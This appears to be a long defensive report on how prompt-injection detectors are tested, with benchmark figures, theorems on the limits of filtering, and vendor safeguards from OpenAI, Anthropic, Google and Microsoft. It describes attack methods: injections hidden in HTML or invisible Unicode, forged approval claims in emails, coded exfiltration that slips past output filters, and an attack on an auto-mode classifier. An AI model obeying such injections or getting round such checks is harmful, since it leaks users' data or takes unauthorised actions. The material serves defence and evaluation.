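The false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts the tester picks. NotInject, a dataset published with *InjecGuard* in 2024, has 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three words that are common in attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote the sentences and people checked them. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the sentences, ProtectAI's second classifier flagged 43%, and the commercial product Lakera Guard flagged 12%.

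A detector can do well on NotInject by flagging very little. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, flagged one of the 339 sentences but caught only 28% of the attacks in the same study, while Prompt Guard caught 97%. InjecGuard, a detector built by the university researchers who created NotInject, flagged 13% of the sentences and caught 77% of the attacks. It had the best average among the specialised detectors, though the researchers had also chosen the tests. They warn that NotInject may understate false alarms in specialised fields such as medicine and finance.

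Newer models do better on these sentences. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and four of the 113 with three. But the dataset has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train their models to handle such sentences.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) includes a harder set of 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections and wrote the other 600, and a second person who checked the labels of 200 prompts disagreed with one. The best of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data, where it flagged just over 1% of harmless prompts. On the harder set, it flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the ones Shire and Kim wrote.

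Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. With F1 held at 0.95 or above, the detector's lowest achievable false positive rate on the public prompts averaged 23%. In one training run, it gave 32% of the harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or higher, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also have let through many attacks. Extra training on harmless examples removed nearly all the false alarms on the prompts Shire and Kim had written, but not those on the public prompts.

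Even a simple list of phrases and patterns had this weakness. It caught only 3.5% of attacks and raised no false alarms on ordinary text, yet it flagged 23% of the harder set.

These rates are for difficult prompts, which would be rare in most companies' traffic. An IT department that discusses prompt injection every day would see more false alarms than a purchasing department. The subject of a text can also matter in less obvious ways. Two of Shire and Kim's detectors flagged about 25% of harmless texts from the European Court of Human Rights, but under 0.2% of harmless medical texts.

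### Tool results and web pages

The buyer's assistant mainly needs protection from indirect injection, which must be tested with different material. Liu, who works at a Japanese university and had no detector of his own in the test, used two simulated agent environments. AgentDojo provided 339 harmless tool results from 97 tasks, plus a separate set of 585 harmless and 432 injected results for measuring detection. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, provided 1,533 harmless results, and Liu created 584 injected ones by adding attacks to product names. A third set came from BIPIA, an older benchmark with attacks in emails, tables and answers about code.

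The table covers seven of the fifteen detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless results. The last three columns give detection rates with the false positive rate held at 1%.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
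|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

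False alarms add up because an agent reads several results per task. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 30% of harmless results, which was enough to block 69% of the tasks. It flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails, so a company that tested it on staff correspondence would not have seen the problem.

PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Detectors that raised many false alarms in one agent environment tended to do so in the other, but detection rates carried over poorly. A company can therefore learn something about false alarms from someone else's test, but should measure detection on its own kind of text.

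ProtectAI's second classifier performed very differently across tests. It caught 99.9% of attacks as part of LLM Guard, 86% in Shire and Kim's main test, 49% in the *InjecGuard* study and 0.5% on AgentDojo. The thresholds differed, and Liu's condition was the strictest, but any one of these figures alone could mislead a buyer.

Liu picked each 1% threshold on the same harmless results he used for the test, which favours every detector. He also left out commercial services whose models cannot be downloaded, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields.

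The largest test on web pages, by Chen and colleagues, has 38,675 pairs of pages, of which 32,187 contain injections from live websites. Each attacked page is paired with an otherwise identical clean copy, as in Kale and Vishwanath's tests. The researchers used 9,175 pairs for testing and prompted sixteen models to detect injections.

On the HTML version of the pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacks but flagged 14% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% of attacks and flagged only 4% of clean pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught about 98% of attacks but flagged two thirds of clean pages. Perplexity's own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, did best, catching 98% of attacks and flagging 1.4% of clean pages. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

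Perplexity has an interest in that result. Its detector also had an advantage because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while the general models were given only a prompt. Its false positive rate rose to 7.4% on a Markdown version of the same pages. The vote that selected the live injections excluded pages on which the voting models disagreed, so the test probably contains few subtle attacks. GPT-5.5 was both one of the voting models and one of the models tested.

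Chen and colleagues also found that in 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection during a task, the same model flagged that injection in a separate detection test. A model's ability to recognise attacks therefore poorly predicts whether it will resist them during a task, and a separate check beforehand may catch some attacks that the model would obey.

### Invisible characters and normalisation

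Published tests of detectors on invisible characters are scarce. None of the benchmarks above compares a detector's accuracy before and after normalisation, and none reports a separate result for tag characters. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if the injection also appeared in the page's screenshot, which should exclude invisible text. Shire and Kim included 405 disguised attacks, some with zero-width characters, and their best detector caught 99% of the 405. But that detector had been trained on the same kinds of disguise, and they did not test it on text that had been cleaned first.

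*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) provides the closest evidence, though it measured whether models obeyed injections, not whether detectors flagged them. Guo and Wei, of the University of Wisconsin, made 6,200 pages in the style of social media and placed instructions in them in five ways. Language models then answered questions using the pages. The table shows how often the models followed the injected instruction.

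| Where the instruction was | No defence | HTML cleaning | Unicode normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages in the HTML | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average of all five ways | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Normalisation removed about two thirds of the successful zero-width attacks but did almost nothing about text hidden by formatting. It added only about 5 milliseconds to an answer that typically took a second, so the delay is hardly a reason to leave it out. HTML cleaning was effective against text hidden by formatting but did almost nothing about zero-width attacks. The full set of defences also required the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence.

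The test did not include tag characters. Its 23.2% is far above what Graves measured for models with neither hints nor a code tool, so the two studies probably used zero-width characters differently. The reduction from normalisation is more informative than the starting rate.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) directly compared results before and after normalisation in a neighbouring field, the detection of AI-written text. One detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written documents as AI-written when they contained zero-width characters, and 1.0% after normalisation. Using an official Unicode list of lookalike characters replaced more of them than using the researchers' shorter list, but it increased false positives for four of nine detectors.

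An application can also clean the model's replies, which *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) tested as a defence against hidden data. If a detector finds suspicious Unicode in a reply, the system normalises the text and removes every character in Unicode's format category, which includes tag characters. If the detector flags a reply for another reason, a language model paraphrases it. Paraphrasing takes more computation and may change details that the user needs, so stolen data in tag characters should be easier to remove than a message concealed in ordinary wording. But deleting the whole format category also deletes the joiners that some emojis and Indian scripts need.

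*PhantomLint* (2025) searched PDFs for text that software can read but people cannot see. On 3,257 papers accepted by the machine learning conference ICML, the tool raised three alarms, all false, for a false positive rate of 0.09%. The errors occurred mostly because character recognition had failed on non-English letters. The conference's organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them before publication or the tool missed them.

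### What a fixed test set leaves out

A detector can do well on a test because it has trained on similar material. Liu searched PIGuard's public training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. His main results exclude attacks that appear in that data, but this lowered PIGuard's detection rate only from 97.9% to 95.1%, so memorised sentences explain little of its success. The remaining attacks still came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables, which real attackers have no reason to copy. Outsiders can rarely check for such overlap, and Liu had enough information to try for only two of the fifteen detectors.

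Test sets also become outdated, so a detector's score on an old set can stay the same while its performance on current attacks gets worse. Gakh and Bahsi selected attacks that worked on GPT-3.5, already an old model in 2025. When Chen and colleagues extended Perplexity's earlier benchmark, they had to add categories such as fake policy updates and fake verification requests because these had become common on live websites. In 24% of their pairs, the injection was in a different language from the page, which Shire and Kim's English-only benchmark cannot cover.

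As in tests of the models themselves, attacks adapted to their target succeed more often than those in a fixed set, sometimes far more often. Liu therefore treats his detection rates as upper bounds, but his false positive rates do not depend on what attackers do.

Defenders reply that a detector can be useful even if it misses some attacks. On pages from real websites, Guo and Wei's adapted attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time without defences and 5.4% with all defences in place. Liu recommends using a detector as one filter alongside measures that keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that plans its actions.

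A second layer of defense helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first. If a detector stops 70% of injections, the buyer's approval screen stops half, and the two fail independently, 15% get through. But an injected instruction that reads like ordinary business may get past both the detector and the buyer for the same reason, in which case more than 15% get through.

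## Arguments about what detection can guarantee

A measured detection rate applies only to the attacks tested. A guarantee would also have to cover attacks that nobody has written yet, and several groups of researchers have argued that no detector that judges meaning can guarantee this. The simplest version of the argument is a comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection.

### Why the fix for databases does not carry over

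SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose the buyer's company has a web page for looking up suppliers by name. If the program pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command, the visitor can type something that the database will treat as part of the command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately. Whatever the visitor types, the database only looks for a supplier with that name.

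On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous because it can undermine efforts to reduce the risk. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He describes detection, training and marking as attempts to add a distinction between commands and data that the technology lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix as thorough as parameterised queries are for SQL injection.

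David C prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its own on their behalf. The email assistant fits this description because it can read the buyer's whole mailbox and the supplier cannot. Developers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and less harmful. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

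This is an expert's cautiously worded judgement about current models. By rotating embeddings, Zverev and colleagues showed that a model's architecture can carry some information about which words are data, although their models still followed some injected instructions.

### What the theorems assume and prove

Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to filters. Models read and write code, so a filter that must judge what the code would do cannot always be right. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

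According to one theorem about texts of limited length, a filter on a model's output must allow either all such texts or none. The theorem assumes that the model can rewrite its output in any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter does not know which codes the recipient can undo. It also assumes that a coded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden.

A filter might allow "Deliveries move to Tuesdays" and forbid a sentence revealing a rival's prices. Two people could agree on a code in which the first sentence stands for the second. To block the forbidden meaning, the filter would have to forbid the first sentence too, and the same reasoning applies to every other allowed sentence.

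No company would use such a strict filter, because it would block every harmless reply that might be a code. The theorem still matters for data theft. If an injected instruction makes the assistant disguise the prices before sending them, the application cannot rule out a leak by checking the wording alone, though it can stop the message by checking the recipient's address. Glukhov and colleagues likewise recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

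Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study filters outside the model. Their main theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, cannot inspect its internals, and must let through a varied supply of harmless prompts. It also assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve. Under these assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from harmless ones. A related theorem shows that, for some models and some standards of harm, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful outputs, even with more computing time than the model.

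These theorems prove that such models exist, but they don't show that the buyer's assistant is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may behave in a contrived way, but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Graves's experiment is a mild parallel, because models with a code tool could decode hidden text that a small classifier might not understand. The theorem about prompts does not cover a judge as powerful as the model or a probe that reads the model's activations.

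Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove the point about tokens in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They consider models that process trusted and untrusted text together, with no enforced separation, and use the result to decide whether to call a tool. Suppose a detector must tell from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text was trusted, and both answers are equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of those numbers differ between trusted and untrusted text, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best detector would be wrong 1% of the time.

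Some overlap is certain for single words, because "renew" has the same embedding in a system prompt and in an email. Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the numbers the model computes later, which also reflect context, overlap too. Their definition of security is also narrow, because it requires only that the model make the same decision however someone encodes the same content. A model that obeyed the supplier's sentence in every encoding would therefore count as secure. The theorem does not cover designs in which a separate program decides which tool calls to allow.

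The argument that best fits an ordinary email assistant assumes nothing unusual about the model. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider two situations that look identical to the agent. Suppose a supplier writes that the buyer's director approved a renewal on Monday, and the assistant may confirm approved renewals. It should confirm only if the claim is true. Because the assistant can't distinguish a true claim from a false one here, it confirms with the same probability p in both cases. It therefore falls for the lie with probability p and blocks the genuine approval with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 100% however good the model is.

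A call to the director would settle the matter. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not claim that such pairs always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

They also tested Meta's two Prompt Guard classifiers on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which either said the assistant was authorized to act or did not. The classifiers ranked the email with the claim higher about as often as guessing would, with values of 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Prompt Guard 2 was at a disadvantage because it looks only for explicit attempts to override instructions, and these emails contained none. Still, a company that relied on it would have had no warning of the false claims.

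### The case for imperfect detectors

A proof that a detector must miss some attacks does not show how often it will miss them. Rice's theorem also rules out a perfect detector of malicious software, but companies still have good reason to run antivirus programs.

Real attackers also have less time and knowledge than the theorems assume. The supplier usually cannot see what the assistant did with his email, and David C notes that failed tool calls could reveal repeated attempts early. Google's search of the web found few advanced injections, so a detector that stops crude attacks may stop most of the attacks a company receives.

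A public challenge in 2026 supports this view. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, according to Willison (2026). If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attackers of that kind was probably below 0.05%. But Willison objects that these failures don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated method would also fail.

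Developers can also block some narrow kinds of attack completely. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish rules about meaning from rules about patterns, and a program can check the rules about patterns with certainty. If an application deletes every tag character from everything the model reads, no instruction written in tag characters can reach the model, but instructions written in other characters still can.

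### When layers multiply protection

Companies usually respond to imperfect detectors by adding more of them. The probability that an attack gets past two detectors is the probability that the first misses it, multiplied by the probability that the second misses an attack the first missed. This second probability is higher if both detectors tend to miss the same attacks.

Two detectors can share a weakness even if their errors are independent within each type of attack. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are subtle, and each detector misses 1% of the crude ones and 90% of the subtle ones. Each detector then misses 9.9% of all attacks. About 8.1% get past both, rather than the 1% that multiplying the overall miss rates would give, because nearly everything that passes the first detector is subtle. An attacker who sends only subtle attacks gets 81% of them past both detectors.

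Some evidence suggests that different models share weaknesses. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used an automated attacker to revise emails until an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply the user had not authorised, which worked in 96.7% of cases. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. These models were acting as assistants, not detectors, but the result gives reason not to assume that a judge from another company will make unrelated mistakes. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a similar concern, that a language model used as a detector is itself prone to following instructions, the same weakness it is meant to guard against.

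How much a layer of defense helps can also depend on the attacks it faces. In Anthropic's browser tests from November 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. On a later set of stronger attacks, the best safeguards from November reduced the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The tests also differed in other ways, including how much the model reasoned before acting.

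Layers of defense are more likely to multiply protection when they use different evidence. Google's Chrome browser has an agent that reads web pages and plans actions, and a separate model that approves or rejects each action. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the second model receives only information about the action, without the unfiltered content of the page, so an injected instruction cannot reach it directly. The attacker has to make the agent propose an action that seems to fit the user's request. This is harder for a payment to a stranger than for an email to a regular supplier.

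### What the companies promise

None of the four large companies promises to detect every injection. They differ in how much they let an agent do while detection remains imperfect.

OpenAI has become more sceptical of input filters. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that OpenAI aims to make attacks steadily more difficult and costly. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch fully developed attacks, and compares their task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore also limits what a successful attack can do. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a check called Safe Url is meant to block the transmission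 or show the user what would be sent.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented Lockdown Mode on 13 February as an optional setting for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI first offered it only to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also restricts or turns off images in replies, Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads and live connections to other services. Administrators can still allow particular apps and actions, and each exception may again allow data to leak.

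Lockdown Mode's guarantee covers data leaving the system, so injected instructions can still reach the model. OpenAI's help page, quoted in *OpenAI Help* (Willison, 2026), warns that an injection in a stored page or uploaded file could still affect a reply's accuracy. If the buyer uploaded the supplier's email in Lockdown Mode, the assistant could still recommend renewal in its summary, but it would have fewer ways to send a rival's prices to the supplier.

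Anthropic relies more on detection. Claude in Chrome can now act without asking the user each time, because probes scan what it reads and a classifier compares each planned action with the user's request. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without these safeguards and never with them. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.3% of the time with the safeguards. Anthropic still calls prompt injection "a moving target". It earlier wrote that no browser agent was immune and that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

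Google combines detection with fixed limits in Chrome. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot flag everything. The design also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task and separates those it may only read from those where it may click and type. The first version tracked only the second group, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks. The agent must ask before visiting certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and is meant to pause before making a purchase or sending a message.

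Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It classes Prompt Shields as probabilistic and does not rely on blocking every injection. It adds access controls, blocks known ways of sending data out, and asks for the user's consent where neither is enough. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it.

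### Willison's objection

Willison accepts that detectors and training have made attacks much harder, but he objects to giving an agent dangerous permissions when its safety depends on another AI system recognising the danger.

His main example is auto mode in Claude Code, where a classifier decides whether the agent may act. Anthropic tested human approval by showing 1,053 paid developers one clearly dangerous request during a work session. Only 13.6% refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of such actions. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant approval requests, but he pointed out that it would still miss 11% of the dangerous actions, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result.

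Less than three weeks later, Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that Rehberger had found an attack, which Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, the classifier allowed a malicious program to start and then stopped Claude from shutting it down. The attack was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. It still supports Willison's wider point, since the classifier was supposed to stop harmful actions whatever their cause. He and Rehberger recommend running agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach.

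The 13.6% figure also weakens the case for user approval as a last layer of defense. Google and Microsoft ask for approval mainly before important actions, so their users may pay more attention than developers who approve one command after another. But neither company's account includes data on how often users refuse a harmful request.

Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because its limits do not depend on an AI system's judgement. Fixed rules can have gaps too. Claude's web tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but the researcher Ayush Paul found an exception that let him extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception. But developers can find a gap in a fixed rule by examining the rule, and closing the gap stops the attack however it is worded.

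### What the alternatives guarantee and cost

Marking untrusted text is the least demanding alternative. Besides encoding a document, Microsoft's Spotlighting can put random markers before and after it or a special character between all its words. The system prompt tells the model not to obey any marked text. The markers resemble the slot in a parameterised query, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat the marked text only as data, so Microsoft classes the method as probabilistic. Heavier marking may also make the document harder for the model to use.

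Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, so that it follows the user's instructions over those in an email. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it does not guarantee that the model will resist new ones, and it can damage other abilities. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection. They gave both models emails containing 4,300 injections and asked them to summarise the emails and report anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email for the attackers, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of the injections, while the original reported 89.8%. *ResumeShield* presents this kind of training as the best evidence that models can separate instructions from data, but customers can use it only if they can train the model.

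Restricting access can provide a firm guarantee, because software outside the model enforces the limits. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the assistant could not search the buyer's mailbox while handling the supplier's email, because the supplier cannot search it. No wording in the email could then make the assistant leak the rest of the mailbox. But the assistant also could not compare the new prices with a rival's quote from last week, which the buyer may want it to do.

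CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, tries to keep more of that usefulness by separating control from data. A model first turns the buyer's request into a short program without reading the email. For a summary, the program might fetch the email, summarise it and display the result. The email's text enters only as data for those steps, so the supplier's sentence cannot add a step that confirms the renewal. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against the company's rules before every tool call.

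The guarantee covers the agent's actions, provided that the rules and the software are correct, but the summary can still contain the supplier's advice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the programs use a restricted form of Python, and that some features of the language make it difficult to give strong guarantees about how data flows. The company also has to write rules for every tool, and rules that are too loose would let a harmful action through. Microsoft's FIDES likewise aims for deterministic protection by controlling where information can flow.

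Strict separation works badly when the right action depends on what an email says. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of a travel refund that needs the department head's approval. If the approval arrives by email and email content may not influence the agent's actions, the agent will ignore a genuine approval as well as a forged one. Someone would then have to check with the department head and issue the refund by hand.
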